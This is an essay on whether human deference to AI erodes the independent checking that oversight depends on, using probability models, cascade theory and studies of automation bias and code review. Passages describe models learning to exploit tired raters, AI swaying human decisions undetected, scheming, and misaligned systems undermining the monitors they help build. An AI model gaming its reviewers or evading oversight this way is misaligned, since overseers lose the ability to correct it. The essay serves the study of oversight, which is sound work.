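# Does human deference to AI erode the independent checking that oversight needs?

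## The question and the argument behind it

Human oversight of AI means having people examine what an AI system produces or does, so that they can correct the system, restrict it or switch it off. It is part of laws, company policies and most proposals for using powerful AI safely. Oversight depends on people forming their own judgements. When an AI system is usually right, this starts to look like wasted effort, and people may simply accept its output. Whether that habit erodes the checking that oversight needs is a question about both human behaviour and information.

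Suppose a software company uses an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) to write changes to its billing system. Company rules require a human engineer to approve each change. One engineer has approved several hundred of the agent's changes this month, and only a handful caused trouble. The latest change comes with a clear summary and passes the automated tests, and the engineer approves it without opening the code.

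The code is probably fine, but nobody looked at it. Other people then use the approval, taking it to mean that a person checked the code and found it sound. The operations team treats it as permission to put the change live. The agent's developer may count it as a success when training the next version. A manager deciding whether to let the agent work on payments too sees a very high approval rate. A year later, an auditor asks for evidence that humans reviewed the agent's work and receives a log of several thousand approvals.

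### Where oversight uses human judgement

Human judgement enters oversight at four places, and the engineer's click touched each of them.

During training, developers ask people to rate outputs or choose between them, then adjust the model to produce more of what people preferred. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Records of ordinary use matter too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that companies often evaluate deployed agents by signals such as task completion and user disapproval.

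Before releasing a model, developers test it on a set of tasks, and someone has to decide what counts as a right answer or an unacceptable action. On hard tasks, the only available standard may be an expert's opinion.

Once the system is in use, people monitor it by approving its actions, reading alerts and deciding when to step in. The EU's AI Act makes this kind of oversight a main safeguard for high-risk systems. It also expects overseers to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice, or its lack of warnings, instead of checking for oneself.

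Audit comes afterwards, and the auditors often work outside the company. A recent example is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR had unusually good access, but Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public therefore has to rely on the judgement of the few METR staff who saw it.

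### Deference, checks and independent signals

Deference is accepting an AI's output without examining whether it is right. A check, or verification, is an examination that takes effort and could lead someone to reject the output. An independent signal is information about whether an output is right that does not come from the AI that produced it.

A review counts as a check only if it could lead to the change's rejection. A reviewer who reads every line but would approve the change anyway because the deadline is tonight has not checked it. Deference can be reasonable, as it was for the engineer in the example, who had several hundred good reasons to defer.

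An independent signal can come from a person, such as a customer who complains about a wrong invoice, or from an event, such as a server crash. The agent's own summary of its code isn't independent, however clear it is. Passing tests are independent evidence if engineers wrote the tests, but much less so if the agent wrote them along with the code.

### The argument

With these terms the worry takes the form of an argument with four premises.

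1. As AI becomes more reliable, people accept more of its outputs unchecked.
2. An unchecked approval carries no information about whether the output is right.
3. Oversight can correct an AI's errors only with information that the AI did not supply.
4. Nothing restores checking once it grows scarce: no reward draws people back to it, people do not retain the skill for it, and no substitute takes its place.

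Therefore oversight loses the signal it relies on while appearing to work.

Deference is worse than ordinary neglect because the oversight still appears to be working. When reviewers defer to an AI, the company's records are complete and its approval rate may even improve, whereas if it had dismissed its reviewers, the records would obviously be missing reviews.

Premise 1, that people check less as AI gets better, is an empirical claim. Experiments on how people treat automated advice provide direct evidence about it, and it could be true for some tasks and false for others.

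Premise 2, that an unchecked approval is uninformative, is a conceptual point. If the engineer would have approved the change whether it was right or wrong, the approval should not affect anyone's opinion of the change. Real approvals are rarely completely unchecked. An engineer who glances at the screen and would have stopped at a glaring error has checked a little, so the approval is weak evidence that the change is right.

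Premise 3, about information from outside the AI, is also mainly conceptual. An overseer who learns about a piece of code only from the system that wrote it will inherit that system's mistakes. AI systems often find their own errors when asked to look again. This is useful, but it removes only the errors the system can recognise, and oversight exists to catch the others. How far a second, different AI counts as an outside source is a factual question that depends on how often the two systems make mistakes on the same items.

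The remaining premise (premise 4), that nothing restores checking, is empirical and seems the most open to challenge. The decline would stop somewhere if scarce checking became well paid, if people kept the skill and could return to checking when trouble appeared, or if some other method did the job as well. Premise 4 requires that none of these happen. There is a precedent for thinking the first might happen in the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz's model of a market, where gathering information pays better as fewer people do it, so somebody always does. It is an open question whether anyone similarly pays people more to check AI as fewer do it.

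Engineers can defer to the agent without being lazy. Suppose the agent gets 2 changes in every 100 wrong, and reading one change properly takes twenty minutes. Reading a hundred changes then takes about 33 hours and turns up two faults at best. For a good deal of software, an engineer would do better to skip the reading and repair the two faults when they surface. Now suppose the developer updates the agent and its error rate rises to 6 in 100. An engineer who had been reading the changes would probably notice after a few hundred. A team that defers approves every change both before and after the update, so its approval log doesn't reveal the rise. Each engineer's decision to skip the reading was sensible, but it left nobody producing evidence that the agent had got worse. That evidence would have been more useful to colleagues, customers and the developer than to the engineer who did the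 reading.

### How much code AI now writes

The volume of AI output is easiest to count in software. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits in February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent Claude Code. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) put the share at about 90%, based on the securities filing that Anthropic made in October to sell shares to the public. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) reported from the same filing that each engineer's daily code contribution in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

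Anthropic's earlier figure, for the second quarter, was a smaller, eightfold rise in lines of code. Even so, the company conceded that the number "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", as The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work but a better measure of how much there is to read. Suppose a team read every line in 2024 and its output has since grown eightfold. If it spends the same hours reading today, it reads one line in eight. If it triples those hours, since its members no longer write much code themselves, it reads three in eight. The share of unread code rises even though no engineer has become more trusting. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, accordingly describes review as the next bottleneck.

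Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described its own work differently in the same month. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and said humans remain involved even where parts of the work are being automated. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026).

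The 90% and 88% figures measure different things, and neither measures deference, so they don't show that one company defers to AI and the other does not. An engineer at Anthropic may have read a change by Claude with great care, while an engineer at DeepMind may have steered a change with one sentence of instructions and then accepted the result unchecked. The figures do show that engineers at two leading AI developers now have the opportunity to defer to AI on most of their code.

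Some of that code goes into building the next AI. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that in late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The term covers AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. An error that a reviewer misses in that code can end up in the model whose work the same reviewer must judge next year.

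### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's August 2026 position paper is the fullest recent statement of the worry. It reviews other people's studies and uses them to argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities needed to oversee them.

The argument begins with approval fatigue, in which an agent asks for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, so users look for shortcuts. In one study that the paper cites, experienced developers trusted an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. As users get less practice, their skills fade. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that human operators become less prepared for a system's rare failures as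 the system becomes more capable.

Mitchell and colleagues then go beyond the four premises. They argue that if a developer treats approvals from tired reviewers as evidence of success and trains on them, the model can learn to produce what tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make the next reviewer less careful, and the cycle repeats. As they put it, "The human rater can become the exploitable part of the reward channel." On this view, an unchecked approval is worse than uninformative because training on it pushes the model in a bad direction. The mechanism is plausible, and there is evidence for one link in it, since users tend to prefer and trust models that flatter them. The full loop remains a conjecture, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential", and they report no measurement of a deployed agent drifting this way.

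The paper also addresses three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to form stable habits. The difference is real, but the evidence for lasting harm is weaker than they suggest. It consists largely of self-reports, along with brain recordings of people writing essays, a task quite different from reviewing code.

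Another objection is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. The paper partly agrees, but points out that an explanation can itself be wrong or can anchor the reader on the AI's answer, and that no interface removes the fatigue of a long session.

The argument has its strongest reply to the last objection, that better-aligned models will make vigilant oversight unnecessary. A common way to align models is to train them on human preferences, which can correct a model only if the people expressing them have judged its outputs for themselves. When the objection relies on this method, it assumes that people will keep doing the checking that deference may erode.

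The authors claim that checking will not recover on its own. They think developers and employers can keep people engaged by deliberate design, so they would not fully accept the claim that nothing restores checking.

### The counter-case on human oversight

AI developers sometimes rest safety cases on human oversight. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and outside reviewers have examined it. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Part of its reasoning was that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under comparable oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so.

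Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, built a counter-case against that step. They found that the safety case never specifies who reviews, who can refuse, or how quickly anyone can intervene. It also doesn't show that ordinary oversight works on humans. In two disasters, a bad change went through an ordinary channel without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

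The reviewers also doubt that oversight of AI would be as good as oversight of employees, because AI systems work faster and many copies of one model can fail in the same way at once. Review capacity is unlikely to grow with the volume of output, and pressure to be productive favours lighter review. People also tend to trust AI more over time and so scrutinise it less. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

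The reviewers say they are arguing only that the safety case does not justify its conclusion, not that severe harm will occur. They are persuasive on this point, partly because DeepMind had itself listed several of the same doubts and left them unresolved. Their two examples fit the argument less well. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm, though CrowdStrike's exceeds it, at an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Both were failures of human controls over ordinary software, so they show that oversight can let a disastrous change through but leave open whether deference to AI makes this more likely.

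In their review, Barrett and colleagues also warn of a circular dependence. If AI systems help to write the monitors, evaluators and logging tools that later oversee AI, a misaligned system could undermine oversight too. They also describe a slower route that begins without a hostile system, in which staff come to rely too heavily on the current model, the organisation's defences gradually weaken, and a later model exploits the gap. They present this route as possible and do not estimate how likely it is.

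## When a human judgement tells us something the AI does not

Premise 2 is that an unchecked approval carries no information, and premise 3 is that oversight needs information the AI did not supply. Both are easier to judge with numbers.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose an AI has an error rate, p, of 5%. A checker examines every output and rejects 40% of the wrong ones. This catch rate, s, is the probability that the checker judges correctly when the AI is wrong. The checker also mistakenly rejects 5% of the correct ones.

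Out of 10,000 outputs, 9,500 are right and 500 are wrong. The checker approves 9,025 of the right ones and 300 of the wrong ones, so 96.8% of the approved outputs are right. The checker's approval therefore raises the estimated chance that an output is right from 95% to 96.8%. A reviewer who always defers approves all 10,000, so their approval leaves the estimate at 95%.

The checker's rejections are more informative than the approvals. The checker rejects 200 wrong outputs and 475 good ones, so a rejected output has a 30% chance of being wrong, six times the chance before the check. Most of a checker's contribution comes from these occasional rejections, which a reviewer who defers never makes.

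By Bayes' rule, if a checker rejects a share s of bad outputs and a share f of good ones, an approval multiplies the odds that the output is right by (1 − f)/(1 − s). In the example this is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, which raises the odds from 19 to 1 to about 30 to 1. An approval gives no information when f and s are equal. Both are zero for a reviewer who always defers. They are also equal for a reviewer who rejects one output in twenty at random because the manager expects some rejections, so that reviewer's decisions give no information even though they quite often differ from the AI's.

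Most approval logs mix checks with deference, and an approval is weaker evidence when reviewers check a smaller share of the outputs. Suppose reviewers check half of the outputs as above and approve the rest without checking, and nobody can tell afterwards which ones they checked. An approval then raises the estimate from 95% to only 95.9%.

### Why the records look the same

A company might hope to notice the change in its own records, most obviously by tracking how often reviewers object. Let d be the deferring share, the share of approvals given without a check. Because rejections are rare, d is almost the same as the share of outputs that nobody checks. If checkers never reject good work, they object to a share (1 − d) × p × s of all outputs.

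The log contains only the product of these three numbers. If reviewers check everything at first and objections later fall by half, at least three different changes could have caused the drop.

| What changed | AI errors per 1,000 outputs | Objections | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| The AI makes half as many errors | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Unchecked approvals rise from none to half | 50 | 10 | 40 |
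| Checkers catch half as many errors | 50 | 10 | 40 |

A manager who sees objections drop from 20 to 10 will probably conclude that the AI has improved. If that is right, half as many errors now reach customers, but if reviewers have instead started to defer, a third more do. Objections can also stay flat while the AI gets worse. This would happen if the billing agent's error rate tripled after its update while the share of changes that engineers read fell to a third of what it was.

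Counting mistaken objections can partly distinguish deference from an improvement in the AI. If checkers wrongly reject 5% of good outputs, they make about 48 such mistakes per 1,000 outputs at the starting point. If the AI improves, that number rises only slightly, because there are slightly more good outputs to reject. If half the outputs go unchecked, it falls to about 24. A drop in mistaken objections is therefore a sign of deference, but it also happens when checkers become more skilled or when managers discourage complaints. Establishing which objections were mistaken also takes further checking.

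### How a crowd of reviewers can add nothing

Reviewers can often see that a colleague has already approved something. This gives them a reason to ignore even information that they already have.

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagines 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking A is slightly more likely to be better, 51% to 49%. Each person also has a private hint about which is better, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can work out what the first hint was. It cancels their own, so they go by the initial odds and choose A too. They would have chosen A whatever their hint was, so the third person learns nothing from their choice and faces the same decision they did. All 100 end up at A, although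 their hints together make it practically certain that B is better.

If the second person had followed their own hint instead of copying, everyone after them would have gone to B. Banerjee calls this a herd externality, because copying is sensible for the person who does it but harms the people who choose later.

In the same year, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) worked out how often such a crowd goes wrong. An informational cascade starts when a person's best option is to follow earlier choices regardless of their own information. In the simplest version of the model, people choose in turn between two options that are equally likely to be right. Each person has a private signal that is correct with probability a, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

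When a = 70%, the first two people both choose the right option with probability 59.5%, both choose the wrong one with probability 19.5%, and differ otherwise. If they agree, the third person does best to follow them even against a contrary signal, and so does everyone after that. If they differ, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. Eventually a pair agrees, and the probability that they agree on the right option is 59.5/79, or 75.3%. The paper's formula for a long queue, a(a + 1)/(2(1 − a + a²)), gives the same figure.

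About a quarter of cascades therefore settle on the wrong answer, however many people join. A majority vote among 101 people who judged separately, using the same 70%-accurate signals, would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. The one-quarter figure assumes that people with balanced evidence flip a coin. If they follow their own signal instead, about 15.5% of cascades go wrong, and that share doesn't shrink with a larger crowd either.

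*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), discusses a variant that is closer to an AI verdict everyone can see. In it, the first person's signal is slightly more accurate than everyone else's, say 71% against 70%. The first person's choice then always outweighs the second person's own signal. Everyone copies the first person, and the crowd is right 71% of the time, down from 75.3% when all signals were equally accurate.

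A much more accurate first mover gives a better result, but the crowd still adds nothing to it. Suppose an AI that is right 95% of the time approves a code change. Four engineers each form a quick, independent impression that is correct 70% of the time, and all four feel uneasy. Each reasons, correctly, that the change is still about 89% likely to be fine, and approves it. If they had pooled their impressions, they would have found a 61% chance that the change was wrong. All four would feel uneasy about roughly a quarter of the AI's errors, and the log would contain four approvals each time.

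In the original model, a little public evidence can break a cascade, because the crowd's shared belief is barely stronger than one person's signal. Deference to a very accurate AI would be harder to break, since in this example one engineer's open doubt would not change a colleague's decision.

The information is lost because each person passes on a decision but not the reason for it. In both the 1992 paper and the later review, people who can see one another's signals eventually reach the right answer. Courts have long used voting order as a partial defence. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, so that the junior judges could not just follow the senior ones.

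These models overstate how easily human reviewers can form their own judgements, because private signals in the models take no effort to get. A code reviewer gets one only by reading the code. The 2021 review notes that people are more inclined to follow others when they must pay for their own information.

### Accuracy and different mistakes

A reviewer who ignores the AI's verdict and studies the output judges it independently, but may still make the same mistakes as the AI, just as two readers who never speak to each other can both misread an ambiguous contract. Errors are correlated when two judges make them on the same items more often than chance would produce.

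Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the standard formula. If a person is wrong with probability h, the AI is wrong with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong with probability

hp + ρ√(h(1 − h)p(1 − p)).

Suppose the AI is wrong on 5% of items and the person on 20%. If their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong on 1% of items, so the person is right on 80% of the items the AI gets wrong. If the correlation is 0.3, both are wrong on 3.6% of items, and that share falls to 28%. The person is right on 80% of all items in either case, so a company that tested its reviewers only for overall accuracy could not tell the two kinds of reviewer apart.

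This is why a less accurate checker can contribute more than a more accurate one. Imagine an AI that makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs. One checker is as accurate as the AI, but 45 of their 50 mistakes fall on the AI's errors, so they catch only five. Another checker is right only 80% of the time, but their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, so they catch 40. The second checker's approval raises the probability that an output is right to 98.7%, while the first checker's raises it only to 95.5%. However, the second checker also rejects 190 good outputs, so someone has to sort through 230 objections to find the 40 real errors. That extra work might be worthwhile for a billing system, but it would not be for draft emails.

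*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the marginal value of a second source as how much it reduces expected loss for someone who already has the first source and uses both as well as possible. The paper proves that the ratio of this marginal value to the second source's value on its own can be any number from zero upwards. The ratio is near zero when the second source mostly repeats the first. It can be very large when, for example, a clinician and an AI each have evidence of a rare disease that is too weak on its own to justify treatment. The paper considers what an AI adds to a human's knowledge, but the definition applies equally well to what a human adds to an AI's.

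Amin and colleagues also study correlation neglect, the habit of treating overlapping evidence as separate. For example, a manager might read an agent's confident summary, then see the approval of an engineer who read only that summary, and feel doubly reassured. In their model, this double counting can lead a person to make worse decisions with an informative AI signal than without it.

Overseers also do not know exactly how good the AI is, and finding out is part of their job. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can use an AI's prediction and be guaranteed to do no worse than by ignoring it, across a range of possible AI quality. A person who knew the exact statistics could benefit from anything the AI adds. Without them, it is enough that the prediction tracks the truth to some minimum degree and that the AI's errors are not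 positively correlated with the person's. If they are, the guarantee holds only when the AI is good enough, and the person's own judgement noisy enough, to outweigh the correlation. Byun and Wilder see this last case as a step towards automation, since the person is using the AI to make up for their own weakness.

They also found that people's and language models' errors were positively correlated on real forecasting and social science questions. Telling the model to focus on factors others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. People and models seem to share many mistakes even before anyone defers to the AI.

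### What assistance did to 416 raters

Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies, which found that human–AI combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Few of those studies tested anything like the oversight of AI.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared human judgements with those of two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some items asked whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or whether an agent had behaved suspiciously. Others were questions of fact, reasoning or preference. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters. They grouped raters into committees of three, took the most common answer in each as its verdict, and compared these verdicts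 with the models' answers.

The study separates two kinds of disagreement. Opportunity is the share of all items on which the humans are right and the AI is wrong, so listening to the humans would fix an error. Risk is the share on which the humans are wrong and the AI is right, so listening to them would introduce one. The researchers also measured human accuracy separately on the items the AI got right and the items it got wrong. The catch rate is human accuracy on the items the AI got wrong.

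Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the committees were right on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), and only Sonnet was right on 15.5% (the risk). On the items Sonnet got wrong, the committees were right 36.7% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated to Sonnet's, this figure would have been 62.5%, the same as their overall accuracy. These raters had seen no AI answer, so deference to the AI can't explain the overlap in errors. The simplest explanation is that some items are hard for everyone.

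Other raters got one of two forms of assistance. In the first, Sonnet offered three candidate answers in random order, with short reasons, but did not show how confident it was in them. In the second, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| Assistance | Human accuracy when the AI was wrong | Human accuracy when the AI was right | Overall human accuracy |
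|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points | 62.5% → 64.5% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the catch rate fell by about two fifths in both cases. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would have judged the first form of assistance harmless and the second a modest success, yet both made the human verdict less useful for oversight. If every item had only two possible answers, agreement from an unaided committee would have raised the probability that Sonnet was right from 65.3% to about 69.4%, while agreement from an assisted committee would have raised it to only about 66.5%.

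The comparison has real weaknesses. The researchers ran each condition as a separate study and cannot show that they assigned raters at random, so they describe the differences as observational. They also tested each form of assistance with only one model, so they cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Even so, a difference in skill between the groups would not naturally explain the results. Less able raters should do worse whether the AI is right or wrong, but the assisted raters did worse where it was wrong and better where it was right, as one would expect if they were following the AI.

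It is harder to say whether the effect would be as large in a workplace. The researchers chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so the AI was wrong about a third of the time. An engineer reviewing an agent that is wrong 2% of the time has more reason to defer. The raters were also not specialists in the systems they judged.

In one case, an AI trading agent received insider tips, bought shares and told its manager that the tips had played a part. The dataset labels the message as not deceptive, and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet's list gave reasons for both answers, and all three assisted raters called the message deceptive. Two reported only middling confidence and the third reported less, so they seem to have gone along with the AI despite their doubts, much like the four uneasy engineers.

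In another case, raters had to say which of two replies a worried user had preferred. Gemini broke the question into parts and answered each one in favour of the wrong reply. All three assisted raters chose that reply, after 57 to 347 seconds. The unaided raters all chose correctly, in 27 to 80 seconds. Time spent is therefore poor evidence of an independent check if the reviewer spends it reading the AI's reasoning.

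Premise 3 needs some care, because an AI can lead a person to information it did not create. If an agent flags an invoice as wrong and the engineer opens it, the invoice is an independent signal, although the agent chose which one to show. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters relied on AI more sensibly when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict.

The study also supports the point about weak checkers. The unaided committees were slightly less accurate overall than either model, but on seven of the eight datasets they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did. On one set of household robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused two that people accepted.

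These differences are valuable in principle. An oracle that picked the right answer whenever either Sonnet or the unaided committee had it would score 78.0%, almost 13 points above Sonnet alone. The researchers tried to approximate this oracle by routing each item to whichever source seemed more reliable, usually by comparing confidence. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–model pairing. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

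The routers failed mainly because neither the humans' confidence nor the models' predicted their errors well. When a model gave the same wrong answer every time, a rule based on consistency did not refer the case to a human. On unsafe robot tasks, this kept 39 human corrections of Sonnet from being used. Across the three datasets about unsafe actions and deception, two quite different kinds of router each missed about 59% of the available human corrections, compared with 3–4% on the other five datasets.

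## Whether people stop checking AI that is usually right

In Shi and colleagues' study, raters caught fewer of an AI's errors when it helped them, but that AI was wrong about a third of the time. Premise 1 is that people check an AI less as it becomes more reliable, up to the point where it is nearly always right. Psychologists were asking this about automation decades before anyone asked it about language models, and their results help separate causes that the newer studies tend to mix.

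### Earlier work on automation, 1993 to 2023

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were noticing substantially fewer of its failures than those with the alternating one.

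This supports premise 1 only in part. The study compared steady reliability with changing reliability, and the steady group included people whose system was consistently poor. Also, people whose only task was monitoring caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. The lapses seem to have happened because attention moved to the steering and the fuel. Most engineers who approve an agent's changes have other work to do, so they are more like the pilots who were also steering and managing fuel.

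Half an hour is a short shift, though. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017) reviews evidence that people cannot sustain attention efficiently for hours and that they get worse at spotting rare, unpredictable signals over time. It is less clear whether more reliable automation makes this worse. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018) tested whether people's minds wander more when automation is more reliable and found no link, but with only 16 participants it could easily have missed one.

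Rare errors are also hard to spot, even for someone who is concentrating and working without a machine to rely on. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task much like baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They stopped searching sooner when they expected to find nothing.

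If code reviewers behaved the same way, their catch rate would fall from 84% to 70% as an agent's error rate fell from 10% to 1%. Even so, fewer errors would get through, 3 per 1,000 changes instead of 16. The lower catch rate would matter more if the agent later got worse, because reviewers would still have the checking habits they formed when errors were rare.

The remaining cause is that people treat advice as authoritative. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right and some without one. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students watching the instruments unaided. Students also made errors of commission, following the aid about 65% of the time when it recommended a wrong action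 and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Distraction could explain the errors of omission, since a busy person may assume that no alert means no problem. It explains the errors of commission less well, because the students had just been prompted to act and could have looked at the instruments.

Dratsch and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) makes the effect of authority easier to isolate. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% and 46% of the time, respectively. Neither distraction nor the rarity of errors explains much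 of this drop in accuracy, because reading the image was the radiologists' main task and the errors were common.

These causes call for different responses. Freeing reviewers from other work would help with distraction, but it would have done little for the radiologists.

### Answers in place of "I don't know"

When people admit that they don't know something, others learn that it needs a closer look. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit this when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

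In the first four experiments, people in the AI groups chose whether to ask for the AI's answer. In the last experiment, the answer appeared automatically. Some people in the later experiments gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | People | No money at stake: without AI → with AI | Money at stake: without AI → with AI |
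|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% → 6% | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% → 3% | – |
| 2 | 812 | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% |
| 4 | 853 | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Across the experiments that measured accuracy, people with no money at stake were correct 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. Some must have accepted the AI's wrong answer in place of a right one they already had or could have reached. Average confidence also rose, from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100, in the one experiment that measured it.

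Because the AI was nearly always wrong, the share of correct answers in the AI groups roughly measures how often people caught its errors. Putting money at stake raised that share from 10% to 17% in experiment 2, from 11% to 16% in experiment 3 and from 7% to 14% in experiment 4. People who could choose whether to ask the AI also asked it less often when money was at stake, 4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27 in experiment 3. People therefore had some ability to resist the advice but did not use it when nothing was at stake. Even with money at stake, however, people with AI did much worse than people without it. Based on the results of experiment 2, someone with AI would lose an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for someone without it.

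Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants didn't know that. Several leading models often got most of these questions right, so a person with good experience of AI had some reason to expect a correct answer about a film. The experiments show that people extend their trust in AI to questions on which they haven't tested it, and seldom notice when that trust is misplaced, but not that they would go on trusting an AI they had seen fail. Marcoccia and colleagues also say that nobody has tested whether abstention collapses as much when the advice is usually correct, which is the case that matters for premise 1.

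### Looking at code without finding the defect

A study of programmers can show at what point a check fails, because code can be read and run, while film trivia gives people little to examine. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its work without much thought. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This is almost exactly premise 1, though it is one person's recollection.

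The researchers then had 36 people each do six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, it wrote code with an obvious defect, which failed the required tests and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, the defect was silent, meaning the code passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functionality.

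In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not. The researchers followed 71 attempts at silent-defect tasks through the steps that lead to a repair.

| Step reached | Attempts (of 71) |
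|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something that the task's requirements made relevant | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

Participants missed most of the defects because they checked the wrong things. In 23 attempts, they did only generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five, they tested a plausible risk but not the real one. In another five, they had the evidence on the screen but did not see what it meant.

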